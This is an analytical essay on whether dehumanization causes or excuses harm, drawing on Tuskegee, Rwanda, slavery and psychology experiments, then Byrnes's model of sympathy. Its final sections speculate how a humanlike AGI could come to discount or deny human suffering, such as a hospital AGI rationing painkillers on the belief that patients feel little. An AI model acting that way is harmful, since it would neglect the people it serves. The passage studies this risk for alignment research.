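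The documents show more about agency, because researchers had to manage what their subjects might do. Moore wanted to keep procedures out of patients' hearing to avoid alarming them, and Cutler worked in secret. The letter offering the Tuskegee men "special free treatment" makes sense only if its writer expected them to consider the offer and thought they might refuse an honest one.

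## Whether dehumanization comes before the harm or justifies it afterwards

John Heller, who had worked on the Tuskegee study, later called the men in it "clinical material, not sick people." His remark can't show whether he saw them that way while doctors were withholding treatment or came to see them that way because doctors had withheld it. Much of what perpetrators have said about their victims is ambiguous in the same way. So are most surveys, because respondents rate a group's humanity and say whether they support violence against it at the same sitting.

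### Three models and what each predicts

Kelman and Bandura thought dehumanization permits harm by weakening people's usual restraint, so it has to come first. In *Us and Them*, Moshman proposes a similar order for genocide, in which people divide everyone into "us" and "them", come to believe they have no moral obligations to "them", and may then destroy them.

In the rationalization model, people first hurt or exploit a group for some other reason, such as greed, fear or orders, and then adopt a lower view of its members because that view excuses what they have done.

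In the feedback model, dehumanization and harm reinforce each other. Kelman and Hamilton's loop, in which killers come to believe that their victims are subhuman, fits this model if that belief makes the next killing easier. The psychologist Ervin Staub describes a "continuum of destruction", which Taylor (2006) summarizes as a gradual progression from mild hostility and abuse to extermination. Taylor would start the continuum earlier, when people merely sort others into categories.

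| Model | Before the first harm | After it | If people come to think more highly of the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial permits harm | Future perpetrators already think less of the victims than other people do | No further change | They do less harm |
| Harm produces denial | Future perpetrators think much the same as other people | Their view of the victims falls | They feel worse, but do as much harm |
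| Each feeds the other | Future perpetrators may think slightly less of the victims | Their view falls, and those whose view falls furthest do worse harm next | They do less harm, and their view falls less afterwards |

An ideal study would measure what people think of a group, assign some of them at random to harm it, measure their opinions again, and then give everyone another chance to do harm. It would also include observers who knew about the harm but had no part in it. Such a study would be unethical for any serious harm, and historical records seldom show what people thought of a group before they harmed it. Researchers therefore can't rule out a common cause, such as a war that makes people both fear a group and attack it.

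The order also depends on which harm is counted as the first. References to Jews' feelings became rarer in Nazi propaganda before the mass shootings of 1941, so the denial of mind seems to have come before the killing. But it may have served to excuse earlier harms, since the German state had by then been firing, robbing and imprisoning Jews for eight years.

### How an excuse can become a belief

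Suppose a farmer houses seasonal workers in an unheated shed, and two of them fall seriously ill. Rationalization would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The farmer has saved money by doing something that hurt people.
2. He thinks of himself as decent, and what he has done threatens that view, so he feels guilty.
3. He could ease the guilt by heating the shed and paying the workers' medical bills, but this would cost him money.
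4. He decides instead that people like them don't feel the cold as he does. The harm now seems smaller, and so does his guilt.
5. Because the belief brings relief, he holds on to it and avoids asking the workers how they slept.

The farmer could find other excuses, such as blaming the agency that sent the workers or deciding that the workers are thieves who deserve no better. Seeing them as thieves lowers his opinion of them without denying them any mental capacity. Guilt therefore gives people a reason to find an excuse, but it doesn't explain why they would choose one that portrays the victim as less human.

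According to the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict, and they tend to change whichever is easier to change. The farmer can't undo the illness and doesn't want to give up his good opinion of himself, so he changes his opinion of the workers.

Two early experiments tested whether people think less of someone after hurting him. Keith Davis and Edward Jones (1960) had students read an insulting assessment to another student as if it were their honest opinion. Their opinion of him fell most when they had felt free to refuse and did not expect a chance to explain afterwards. David Glass (1964) used false personality test results to raise or lower participants' self-esteem, then had them give someone electric shocks. Those with raised self-esteem who felt they had chosen to give the shocks came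 to like the victim less. This fits the theory that people devalue their victims to protect their opinion of themselves, since a person with a low opinion of himself has less to protect.

In both experiments, the researchers had participants do the harm, so the results don't merely reflect people choosing to hurt those they already disliked. But the researchers measured opinions such as liking, so neither experiment shows that participants thought the victim less human or less able to feel.

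People can also disparage victims they have not harmed. The psychologist Melvin Lerner argued that people need to believe the world is just. An innocent person's suffering threatens this belief, and observers can restore it by deciding that the victim deserved to suffer. In a 1966 experiment by Lerner and Carolyn Simmons, women watched another woman appear to receive painful shocks, and thought worse of her when they expected her suffering to continue and could not stop it.

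*In Search of Experimental Evidence for Secondary Antisemitism* (Imhoff and Messer, 2019) explains how to tell these motives apart. If the motive is guilt, people should think less only of their own group's victims, and should stop once something else has relieved the guilt. If the motive is protecting the group's reputation, they should again think less only of its own victims, but mainly if they identify strongly with the group. If the motive is belief in a just world, they should think less of any innocent victim, whoever did the harm.

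### Reminding people of their own group's killings

In *Not quite human*, Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006) tested whether people infrahumanize a group after learning that their own group killed many of its members. In one of three experiments, participants read a story in which humans were or were not responsible for killing many aliens. They then rated how much the aliens felt each of 59 emotions on a five-point scale. Castano and Giner-Sorolla compared these answers with earlier ratings of how uniquely human each emotion seems. Participants attributed uniquely human emotions to the aliens to a lesser extent when humans were responsible for the killing.

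The other experiments used real history. British participants rated Aboriginal Australians, and White Americans rated Native Americans, with similar results. The effect appeared only when participants saw their own group as responsible for the deaths, not when they simply knew that many people had died. This is evidence that guilt or concern for the group's good name explains the effect better than belief in a just world does.

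Reminders of the killings increased participants' collective guilt, but guilt was unrelated to infrahumanization. If denying emotions to the victims relieved guilt, participants who denied more should have felt less guilty. Two opposing effects could have hidden this pattern: guilt could have led participants to deny the victims emotions, and doing so could then have reduced their guilt. A single measurement of guilt can't show whether this happened. Castano and Giner-Sorolla suggest that people use infrahumanization to regain their composure, and may do so while also supporting reparations.

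In *What do I care?*, Čehajić, Brown and González (2009) reminded 124 non-Indigenous people in Chile of their group's responsibility for past wrongs against Indigenous people. In Bosnia, in an experiment with 158 people, they reminded Serbian participants of their group's responsibility for crimes against Bosnian Muslims. The reminders made participants see their group as more responsible, which was associated with more empathy for the victims. But they also led participants to credit the victims with fewer secondary emotions, which was associated with less empathy and could serve as an excuse for withholding it.

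These experiments are less convincing when examined closely. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (Brennan, Enock and colleagues, 2025) points out that the crucial statistical test failed in the experiment with aliens and in both later experiments. The drop was not clearly larger for uniquely human emotions than for shared ones, so participants may have thought the victims felt less of every emotion. The original researchers nevertheless treated the separate trends as evidence. Several samples were also small groups of psychology students, and the Bosnian participants were teenagers at a single school.

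Čehajić and colleagues counted tenderness, love and remorse among the uniquely human emotions, and anger and disgust among those shared with animals. This choice raises the same doubt as in other infrahumanization studies, because the results fit the derogation that Davis, Jones and Glass found at least as well as a denial of humanity.

### Attempts to find the effect again

Brennan and colleagues looked for the effect in three new studies, with plans registered in advance. In the first, 252 people in the UK read about life in Lagos, Nigeria. One third read that climate change was harming its residents and that people in the UK had contributed to the harm. Another third read about the same harm but learned that oil companies were to blame, and the rest read nothing about harm. All the participants rated how typical each of 16 emotions was of the residents, using the list from the research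 in Chile and Bosnia. The groups judged in the other studies included workers who make cheap clothes in exploitative conditions.

Participants accepted that the harm was real and that their group was more responsible when the text said so. But this did not lead them to deny the victims uniquely human emotions in any of the three studies. Participants who had read about harm thought the victims felt more negative emotions, whether or not those emotions are considered uniquely human, which is a reasonable inference about people whose homes are flooding.

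The studies are good evidence that infrahumanization is not a routine response to collective responsibility. They are weaker evidence about killers, because someone who learns that British emissions contribute to floods in Lagos can easily feel that his own share is tiny, and so may have little guilt to relieve. The first study was also designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one.

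Imhoff and Messer had a similar experience with an effect that Imhoff had reported earlier. Since the 1950s, writers have suggested that some Germans resent Jews for reminding them of German guilt over the Holocaust. In 2009, Imhoff and a colleague reported the first experiment to support this. Some of the 63 participating students read that the victims and their descendants were still suffering. The researchers also connected some students to a supposed lie detector. Among the 48 students who remembered the text correctly, reading about the suffering increased antisemitism, but only in those who thought the machine would expose a lie.

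Imhoff and Messer found no such increase in eight further studies, which included subtler measures of prejudice, participants with less egalitarian views, and a test of whether reminders reduced empathy. The studies mostly measured prejudice, so they are not direct evidence about denial of mind, but they weaken the more general claim that guilt readily turns people against their group's victims. Imhoff and Messer also note that the Germans who voiced antisemitic views in the 1950s may have held them all along, rather than developing them out of guilt.

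People can even excuse their group by emphasizing the victims' humanity. In a study of 58 people, *Moral duty or moral defence?* (Morton and Postmes, 2011) found that members of a perpetrator group who saw themselves as sharing a common humanity with the victims felt less guilt and expected more forgiveness. A second study, with 52 people, found this only when their group's morality was in doubt. The excuse is that cruelty is "only human", so any group might have done the same. Both studies were small, but they show why people who need an excuse for their group don't have to dehumanize its victims.

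The evidence is also mixed when people do the harm themselves. In Rai and colleagues' finger experiments, participants who imagined harming the stranger for money saw him as having less of a mind, but only when he was awake.

### Killing and habit in Rwanda

For *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide* (Luft, 2015), the sociologist Aliza Luft analyzed interviews with 31 Hutu who had taken part in the Rwandan genocide. The interviews came from books by Hatzfeld, Straus and the political scientist Lee Ann Fujii. Many of the participants remembered their first killings as horrifying, and some had tried to protect particular Tutsi. One man asked a local official to spare his parents-in-law, and had to help lead an attack on other people in return.

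Jean-Baptiste, one of the men Hatzfeld interviewed, had a Tutsi wife. Other Hutu told him to kill a Tutsi man if he wanted her to live. He struck the man with a machete, saw the blood and jumped back. He said that he and the others later "got used to killing" and no longer needed threats or orders. Another killer, Ignace, said that the Tutsi "had become people to throw away". Luft concludes that dehumanization resulted from taking part in the violence and was not necessary for starting it.

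The order of events supports the harm-first models, but Luft describes people adapting to killing, as soldiers do in combat, rather than relieving their guilt. Medical students may similarly go from feeling faint at dissections to feeling calm without needing an excuse. Jean-Baptiste already had an excuse, because his wife had been threatened. Davis and Jones found that people mainly disparaged a victim when they felt they had chosen to hurt him, so dissonance theory gives little reason to expect this from a man acting under threat. His growing ease looks more like the adaptation Luft describes.

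Luft has also suggested that people can use dehumanizing talk to justify killings they have already committed. Rationalization would then play a part alongside habit, and the interviews don't provide a way to tell their effects apart.

In *Genocide* (2023), Luft adds evidence about why killing started in some places and not others. Butare, in southern Rwanda, stayed peaceful for about two weeks after the president's death. The government then dismissed and killed the prefect, who had resisted the violence, and residents who had held back began to join in. Luft argues that they joined because they had seen what happened to people who refused, rather than because they had suddenly come to believe the extremists' ideas. In Giti, where moderate leaders stayed in power and extremist militias never arrived, there were no organized massacres by Hutu, and most Tutsi survived.

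Luft's account is plausible for reluctant recruits, but it relies on what killers said years later. A killer is easier to forgive if he says that killing made him cruel than if he says he despised his neighbors all along. Luft checked the interviews against human rights reports and court transcripts, which can confirm where a man was but not what he felt. The account also fits organizers and broadcasters less well. RTLM was calling Tutsi cockroaches before many of its listeners had killed anyone, so public dehumanizing talk came before the killing, even if many killers came to share the view only afterwards.

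### Whether racial doctrine came before Atlantic slavery

Historians disagree about the same sequence over a much longer period. In *Slavery, Race and Ideology in the United States of America* (1990), Fields argues that slavery came first. Virginia's planters wanted labor to grow tobacco, and had treated English servants brutally without any theory of race to excuse it. In her view, a doctrine of racial inferiority became necessary around the time of the American Revolution, when people who claimed liberty as a natural right had to explain why some people had none. Her earlier essay, *Ideology and Race in American History* (1982), also treats race as an ideology with its own history, not as a natural fact that explains the past. This order fits the contrast between Jefferson's tentative suspicion in 1785 and Cartwright's medical certainty in 1851, when slavery was under heavier attack.

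Other historians think that prejudice helped to decide whom Europeans enslaved. Winthrop Jordan argued in 1968 that the English already associated blackness with evil, and Africans with savagery, before they held many slaves. David Eltis later argued that enslaving European convicts would have been cheaper than shipping Africans, but that Europeans would not enslave one another. David Brion Davis, according to The New York Review of Books, thought that color and the meanings people attached to it were a barrier to humane treatment. The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of denial, because Eltis's argument requires only that Europeans denied Africans a moral standing they granted one another, not that they had a theory about Africans' minds. That exclusion could have come before Atlantic slavery, and the detailed claims about dull nerves and weak reason could have developed later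 to defend it.

### Whether dehumanization is only an excuse

Some skeptics go further and say that dehumanization does not cause the harm at all. *Dehumanization is not a thing*, an online forum post, suggests that dehumanizing talk may consist of reasons people invent for reactions they have already had. The talk would then be an effect of whatever drives the violence, and fighting it would leave that cause in place. Showing that the talk came before the violence would not refute this, because leaders can decide on a massacre and prepare their excuses before carrying it out.

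A better test is to change how people see a group and measure whether they become more willing to harm it. In an experiment by Pereira, Vala and Leyens, described in Vaes and colleagues' review *We are human, they are not* (2012), participants were more willing to discriminate against a disliked group when researchers presented it as less human. They also saw the group as a greater threat to their values, which seemed to justify the discrimination. In the thumb experiment by Rai and colleagues, people were likewise more willing to hurt a stranger for money when he was described only as a "man". Participants in both experiments hadn't harmed anyone beforehand, so they had no harm to excuse.

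These effects concern hypothetical choices, and they may not all come from denying humanity. In a thesis, Brennan found that participants' willingness to harm a target depended on whether they thought the target had undesirable traits, not on whether they denied the target uniquely human ones. Humanizing Russian soldiers lowered support for war crimes in an experiment by Landry and colleagues, but it also reduced dislike. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that dehumanization is always just an excuse, but not to say how much violence it causes.

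People also dehumanize groups they have not wronged. *The Ascent of Man* reports that the Ascent gap between Americans and Arabs grew after the Boston bombing, although Americans were the victims. Vaes and colleagues describe two experiments in which pictures or words about human violence led participants to dehumanize an outgroup unconnected to the violence. Guilt cannot explain these results, but fear might.

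Even a belief that began as an excuse can contribute to later harm. Suppose the farmer has decided that his workers don't feel the cold. When they ask for blankets the next winter, he refuses, and this time he doesn't struggle with his conscience. Vaes and colleagues describe a possible real case, in which Dutch participants read about Dutch UN soldiers' failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre. Those who dehumanized Bosnian Muslims more were less willing to support reparations. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if excusing past harm also discourages people from repairing it. Owen (2021) argues in *'A Terrible War of Defence'* that dehumanizing language can help mobilize people for genocide, and that scholars have focused too narrowly on its power to reduce moral restraint.

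The farmer could also teach the belief to his daughter, who has never housed anyone in a shed. Some of the American medical trainees surveyed by Hoffman and colleagues were in a similar position. They had no guilt to relieve about whipping anyone, but they had learned false beliefs about Black people's bodies, of a kind that dates from slavery, and those beliefs affected how they would treat a patient.

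If this is right, the farmer and his daughter should respond differently to being corrected. A doctor who explained how cold affects the body might change the daughter's mind, because she has nothing at stake. The farmer would be more likely to dispute the evidence, or to accept it and decide that the workers are thieves after all.

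## How sympathy can fail in a brain-based model of human motivation

The farmer who decides that his workers don't feel the cold does so to ease his guilt. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks people can have a motive to deny suffering even when they have done nothing wrong. In his theory, sympathy makes another person's pain unpleasant to think about, which gives people a reason to stop sympathizing.

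Byrnes wants to understand human social instincts because he thinks engineers may one day build an AGI that learns and forms motives much as the brain does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he explains that such an AGI would have a reward function, a rule in its code that determines what counts as good or bad for it, and that programmers could write any rule they liked. He suggests starting from human social instincts but leaving out the spiteful ones.

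This is one researcher's theory, and it is only partly tied to known brain circuits. Byrnes places the central circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but the neuron groups it requires are hypothetical, and he can only guess where some of them are.

### Innate rewards

According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The first learns from experience during a person's life. The second is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape this learning.

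A reward in this sense is a signal in the brain, not an object. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the signal makes whatever the mouse had just been thinking about more attractive, so the mouse comes to want cheese. Rewards can also be negative, as with pain. A desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that a single innate circuit produces four kinds of social reward. Which kind a person feels depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

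| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: a friend's pleasure feels good and a friend's suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: a friend's good opinion feels good and a bad opinion hurts |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: an enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with an enemy feels good |

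### How Sympathy Reward works

Suppose a woman sees a colleague cut his hand. In Byrnes's account, her sympathy involves several steps:

1. She notices him. Innate detectors respond to cues such as faces and voices, and she registers him as a person.
2. She gets an impression of how he feels. She has learned from her own injuries that cuts hurt, so seeing his cut briefly activates her idea of pain.
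3. Her brain treats him as a friend or an enemy, which determines whether his pain feels bad or good to her.
4. Her brain also registers how important he seems, through a brief jump in alertness when she notices him. The more important he seems, the stronger her reaction.
5. She feels the resulting pleasure or displeasure, and becomes more inclined to do whatever improves it.

Byrnes does not put numbers on these quantities, but a simple multiplication captures the idea:

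reward = how the person seems to feel × friend or enemy × importance

In this example, severe pain counts as −10, a friend as +1 and an enemy as −1, and importance ranges from 0 to 1. If the colleague is a friend with an importance of 0.8, his pain produces a reward of −8. If he hardly seems to matter, with an importance of 0.1, the reward is only −1. If he is an enemy with an importance of 0.8, the reward is +8, and the woman enjoys seeing him hurt.

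### Rewards from thought alone

People can feel sympathy for a friend in another country whose pain they cannot see. Byrnes explains this by comparing it to fear of spiders. Evolution could equip the brain to detect a large spider in view, but not to detect directly that one is behind the sofa. Closing your eyes doesn't end the fear, so the sight of a spider cannot be the only thing that causes displeasure.

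Byrnes argues that the brain learns which thoughts resemble the sight of a spider and lets those thoughts trigger displeasure too. A man who closes his eyes near a spider stays uneasy because he still believes it is there. Similarly, believing that a friend is suffering can hurt, just as seeing it does. Turning away from someone in pain therefore brings full relief only if the observer also stops thinking about it or comes to believe something more comfortable.

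### An overseer and a field hand

Byrnes lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can miss someone who is suffering. Suppose that on an Alabama cotton plantation in the 1850s, an enslaved woman with a fever is falling behind in the picking. The overseer could fail to sympathize with her in any of these ways:

1. **He doesn't think about her.** He spends the evening with the ledger, where she is only a low weight of cotton.
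2. **He looks at her without registering a person.** He watches a pair of hands move too slowly. Byrnes's own example is seeing someone as an automaton, the word Samuel Cartwright used for enslaved workers who damaged crops.
3. **He sees her as an enemy.** He decides that she is shamming to cheat him, which overseers called "rascality". Her distress now pleases him.
4. **He sees her as unimportant.** He knows she is ill and has nothing against her, but her illness barely affects him. The planter's annoyance about a poor harvest affects him much more.
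5. **He believes she is fine.** He has heard that Black people bear fevers easily, or he hears her singing and concludes that she is content.

These failures involve different attitudes toward her mind. In the second, the overseer overlooks it, at least for the moment. In the fifth, he may be denying her capacity for experience, or he may have misjudged how ill she is. In the third, he must believe that she can suffer, because her suffering is what he enjoys. The theory is therefore compatible with the argument that people who humiliate others recognize that their victims have minds. It also fits the finding by Rai and colleagues that denying victims' minds makes people more willing to harm them for gain, but not as punishment.

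None of the five ways sympathy can fail requires the overseer to believe that she is not human. Cruelty can also occur without any of them, because other motives can outweigh sympathy. Judge Thomas Ruffin, for example, gave masters absolute power without doubting that enslaved people had minds.

### Why sympathy gives people a reason to look away

If the overseer does feel for the sick woman, he can relieve the feeling by letting her rest, but then less cotton would be picked and he might lose his job. He could instead bring about one of the five failures, which would relieve the feeling without those losses. Byrnes thinks people do this through motivated reasoning, directing their attention and beliefs toward whatever feels better. They may look away, come to see the sufferer as an enemy, a non-person or someone unimportant, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing well.

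The overseer needs some reason to believe that she is well while he watches her shake, such as a rumor that she has faked illness before or a doctor's claim that her nerves are dull. He can't simply decide to believe it. If Byrnes is right, a paper like Cartwright's could have been useful to slaveholders who felt no guilt about slavery but disliked watching people suffer.

If people deny minds to others to relieve guilt, only those who feel responsible for a harm should do it, but any bystander might do it to stop feeling sympathy. Experiments by Cameron, Harris and Payne support the sympathy explanation, since participants saw less of a mind in a drug addict when they expected helping him to be emotionally exhausting. Castano and Giner-Sorolla's results fit guilt better, because participants denied the victims emotions only when their own group had done the killing. But nobody in Castano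 and Giner-Sorolla's experiments had to help the victims or keep looking at them, so participants had little to gain by suppressing their sympathy.

### What keeps people looking

Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. In *Social drives 1*, he suggests several reasons why people do, starting with Approval Reward. Worry can also hold a person's attention on something they would rather forget. Love and a general drive to think about other people help too.

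According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Imagined approval has a weaker effect. A man who sits with a dying friend may feel some pride because people he admires would think well of him, even if he never tells them. Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people often feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before they noticed it. Sympathy Reward alone would only make them feel as they did before.

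Approval Reward also restrains sympathy when the two conflict. Sympathy alone gives people some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes, because it responds to how he feels, regardless of what he has agreed to. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops them. This suggests that more sympathy would not have been enough to protect exploited groups. Albert Schweitzer cared about his African patients' pain and still thought he should overrule them as if they were children.

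Approval Reward can fail to check cruelty because its effect depends on whose approval a person wants. In a comment on his essay *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes writes that if the people he respects thought genocide was awesome, he probably would too. The overseer wants the respect of the planter and other overseers, who might despise him for being soft. The German policemen at Józefów faced similar pressure from their comrades. Approval Reward can also miss people in the same five ways as Sympathy Reward. If the overseer regards the sick woman as unimportant, her bad opinion of him will hardly trouble him.

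### Whether empathy arises by default

Byrnes's theory requires a special circuit for sympathy. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that basic empathy needs no such circuit, because it results from the way mammals learn.

Only a few things, such as food and injury, trigger rewards directly, but an animal has to judge many new situations. Its brain therefore learns to predict reward from its internal description of each one. Millidge thinks the descriptions of "I burn my hand" and "Ahmed burns his hand" overlap heavily, because storing every idea separately for oneself and for others could take twice the space and twice the experience. A prediction of pain that someone learned from their own burns would then extend to Ahmed's.

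This would explain why people empathize more with those who resemble them, and why empathy seems widespread among mammals. Millidge cites rats that refuse to pull a lever for food if it gives another rat a painful shock. But an evolved instinct for sympathy could produce the same behavior, so this evidence doesn't show which theory is right.

Byrnes objects that the learning process that causes the spillover should also remove it. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time, but one bite teaches the child that they are different. Likewise, whenever someone watches another person burn his hand, the watcher's brain predicts pain and no burn follows. The brain should soon learn to distinguish watching a burn from being burned, and the spillover should disappear. Yet adults continue to sympathize, and some accept torture for the sake of others.

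Byrnes therefore thinks something must prevent the correction. In his theory, the brain learns to recognize pain only while a person is attending to their own feelings. When the person attends to someone else, the brain uses what it has learned without updating it, so it never learns from Ahmed's burns that other people's pain doesn't matter.

He also points out that people often react to others' feelings with different ones. An enemy's misery can be pleasing, and an angry person may get angrier on seeing that the other person is calm. Simple spillover would produce only matching feelings. Byrnes accepts that spillover may occur briefly in babies, and that the overlap between ideas of one's own happiness and someone else's lasts into adulthood. He thinks evolution may have built sympathy partly out of that overlap.

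In the comments on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge replied that people do lose empathy with repeated exposure. He suggested that where empathy survives, another part of the brain may check whether the person is a friend or an enemy and supply a real reward. He also agreed that the spillover would probably disappear under strong optimization against it. These replies bring his position close to that of Byrnes, who has the better argument about what learning alone would do.

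Because of their remaining disagreement, Millidge and Byrnes explain dehumanization differently. Millidge thinks people start with some empathy for outgroups and learn to suppress it. He cites a brain-recording study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, who at first responded with empathy to both groups and then suppressed the response to the other side. He suggests this is why mass murder seems to require a long period of dehumanization. The Rwandan interviews fit this poorly, since many killers described horror at their first killings and indifference only later. In Byrnes's account, people can suppress sympathy but don't have to, because it never begins if they aren't paying attention.

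Commenting on *Against empathy-by-default*, Matthew Barnett argued for a third explanation: in a well-run society, people learn that hurting others seldom benefits them, and come to treat this lesson as a moral principle. Byrnes answered that people also learn to wear comfortable shoes, but nobody thinks wearing tight ones is immoral. He thinks an innate wish for approval turns some useful habits into moral rules.

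Another reader observed that a person can ignore the feelings of someone with almost no power and face almost no consequences. This nearly describes the overseer's situation, except that he could not ignore the woman's agency, because he had to anticipate whether she might run away or break her tools. He could, however, follow her plans closely while largely ignoring her pain.

### Compassion for enemies and the problem of testing the theory

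A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that soldiers can feel compassion for a wounded enemy while still opposing him, which should not happen if seeing someone as an enemy makes his suffering pleasant. The reader cited a survey in Afghanistan in which 63% of respondents said they would help a wounded enemy combatant who had killed someone close to them.

Byrnes replied that the same person can seem like an enemy or a friend at different moments, depending on what the observer pays attention to. Someone might deplore Genghis Khan's killings and admire his leadership in the same sentence. A soldier might see an enemy when he looks at a wounded man's rifle and a frightened boy when he looks at the man's face. Byrnes added that people have some control over their attention, and that some take pride in compassion and others in viciousness.

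This is plausible, but it lets the theory explain mercy and cruelty equally well after the event. The reader complained that Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears" as he went. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations afterwards and said much of his reply was low-confidence brainstorming.

The reader then proposed an experiment that would record the muscles used for smiling and frowning while participants thought alternately about someone's good and bad qualities. If people can't see someone as a friend and an enemy at once, the smile and the frown should alternate instead of appearing together. Byrnes doubted that this or almost any similar experiment would be worth doing. If the two appeared together, he could say participants had switched too quickly for the equipment to detect. He gave stage fright as another example. If anxious speakers looked at the audience's eyes more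 than others did, he could say eye contact causes the fear. If they looked less, he could say they were avoiding it.

Byrnes said he almost never has two plausible hypotheses that an experiment could distinguish, because it is hard enough to find one that fits everything known about the brain and everyday life. For his related theory of laughter, he is more hopeful about tracing neurons in rodents.

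Byrnes's claim that people look away to escape sympathy might be easier to test than the circuit behind it. Researchers could measure how long people keep watching someone in pain when they can help easily, when helping requires a sacrifice, and when they can't help at all. The theory suggests they will look away soonest when they can't help, because looking away is then their only relief. But if they kept watching, Byrnes could attribute it to worry holding their attention.

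## Whether a humanlike AGI could come to deny human minds

If engineers gave an AGI a version of Sympathy Reward, they might also give it the human ability to ignore suffering. The argument that such a system could come to deny human minds has four premises:

1. People with normal social instincts have denied the minds or moral standing of those they dominated.
2. Their instincts allow this, and false beliefs alone do not explain it.
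3. A humanlike AGI would share those instincts.
4. Its position toward humans would set off the same failures of sympathy.

The argument shows only that a humanlike AGI could come to deny human minds, not that it would, because people with the same instincts also campaigned against slavery.

### Objections to the four premises

The historical record contains less denial of mind than the first premise may suggest. Ruffin, Taney and Sims all acknowledged that the people they harmed could understand or suffer. The premise still holds because it also covers moral standing, which most of the records show people denying. But the human cases suggest that an AGI would be more likely to know that people suffer and give it little weight than to believe that they don't suffer.

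Ignorance is the main rival explanation to the second premise. The medical trainees who held few false beliefs about Black people's bodies showed no bias in the treatment they recommended, and an AGI that had read all of modern biology would not believe Samuel Cartwright's claims. Yet slaveholders could have checked those claims by observing the people they enslaved, and ignorance does not explain why Alabama's judges overlooked an enslaved person's will only where recognizing it would have led to freedom. Self-interest might explain this without any role for social instincts, so the premise is safest in the weak form that these instincts failed to prevent the denial.

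The third premise can be disputed because nobody has to copy every human instinct. Byrnes would leave out the spiteful ones. But of the five ways he describes of failing to sympathize with someone, only seeing the person as an enemy involves spite. An AGI that took no pleasure in anyone's pain could still find a person unimportant or fail to think about her.

If Millidge is right that empathy arises from ordinary learning, an AGI might acquire it without a special circuit. However, his mechanism requires one's own experiences to overlap with someone else's, and a system that has never had a body would have little to compare with the pain of a burned hand. Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that further learning would remove this empathy anyway.

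One objection to the fourth premise is that people often care deeply about beings much less capable than themselves. Many parents would die for their baby. An AGI might also have less reason to be cruel than an overseer did, since it would gain nothing from exhausting human workers if machines did most of the work. These are good reasons to doubt that a gap in ability would be enough. But a baby's face and cries arouse human instincts directly, and Byrnes thinks love depends on a different circuit from sympathy. An AGI with only a copy of Sympathy Reward might lack the instincts and love that protect babies.

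### Less capable, or less able to feel

Suppose an AGI runs a hospital and notices that no doctor can follow its reasoning about drug interactions. It could rightly conclude that humans are worse than it is at this kind of reasoning, but not that the patients feel less pain, because being worse at reasoning doesn't make a broken leg hurt less.

People don't reliably make this mistake, since Malle found only a weak link between judgements of self-control and of feeling. An AGI that copied human habits of judgement would therefore need something else to make it draw one conclusion from the other.

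A motive could lead a humanlike AGI to deny human minds. If the hospital were short of painkillers, the AGI would find rationing them less unpleasant if it believed that patients feel little. The AGI might also generalize from itself. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that people who assume others are like them can want for someone else what they would want for themselves. An AGI that could turn down its own distress at will might assume that a patient could do the same.

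An AGI could also decide that the interests of less capable beings count for less, without asking whether those beings feel. Jefferson rejected this reasoning in his remark about Newton. Such an AGI would have made no mistake about pain, so teaching it more about pain would not change its mind.

An AGI that predicts people well is unlikely to hold false beliefs about their minds for long. To predict that a patient will refuse an operation, it has to keep track of what she fears, remembers and intends. If it got these wrong, its predictions would fail and it would learn from the errors. This corrects false beliefs about agency more reliably than false beliefs about experience. An AGI could predict the patient's every groan and still believe she feels nothing, because accurate predictions don't settle whether anyone feels anything.

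Language models, the systems behind chatbots, show a limited version of this separation. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) gave three small models standard tests of inferring mental states, and separately asked them how much of a mind various things have. The models rated animals' minds lower than human respondents did. When the researchers counteracted the models' safety training, the ratings rose for animals, robots and chatbots, but performance on the tests did not change significantly. This shows that a system's skill at inferring mental states does not determine which beings it credits with them. Ratings of human minds moved much less, so the study is not evidence that models doubt human minds.

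The more serious possibility is that an AGI would know what people feel and not care. In Byrnes's theory, Sympathy Reward responds to what a person is thinking at the moment, not to everything the person knows. The hospital's AGI could describe a patient's pain accurately whenever a doctor asked, but hardly ever think of it while drawing up schedules. Harris and Fiske's second scanning study suggests that a simple question can interrupt this kind of oversight in people. But a question would not help if the AGI had already considered the pain and given it no weight, as an interrogator does with a prisoner's pain.

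### What might trigger the denial

The table lists seven features of the situation an AGI might be in and shows how well evidence from humans supports each as a cause of overlooking or denying minds. Applying any of them to an AGI is conjecture, because every experiment was done on humans.

| Possible trigger | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A power gap | Supported, but size unknown | A few small and dissimilar experiments |
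| Using people as means | Mostly conjecture | Better evidence that denial makes exploitation easier than that exploitation causes denial |
| The cost of attending to suffering | Some support | People saw less mind in an addict when they expected helping to be exhausting |
| Contact through text alone | Supported for agency | People credited speakers with more thought when they heard them than when they read their words |
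| Conflict | Supported as an association | Low Ascent ratings on both sides of the 2014 Gaza war |
| Harm that needs an excuse | Mixed | Early experiments found an effect that later ones did not |
| A great difference in speed | Conjecture | Four studies of visible movement, at speeds far closer to our own |

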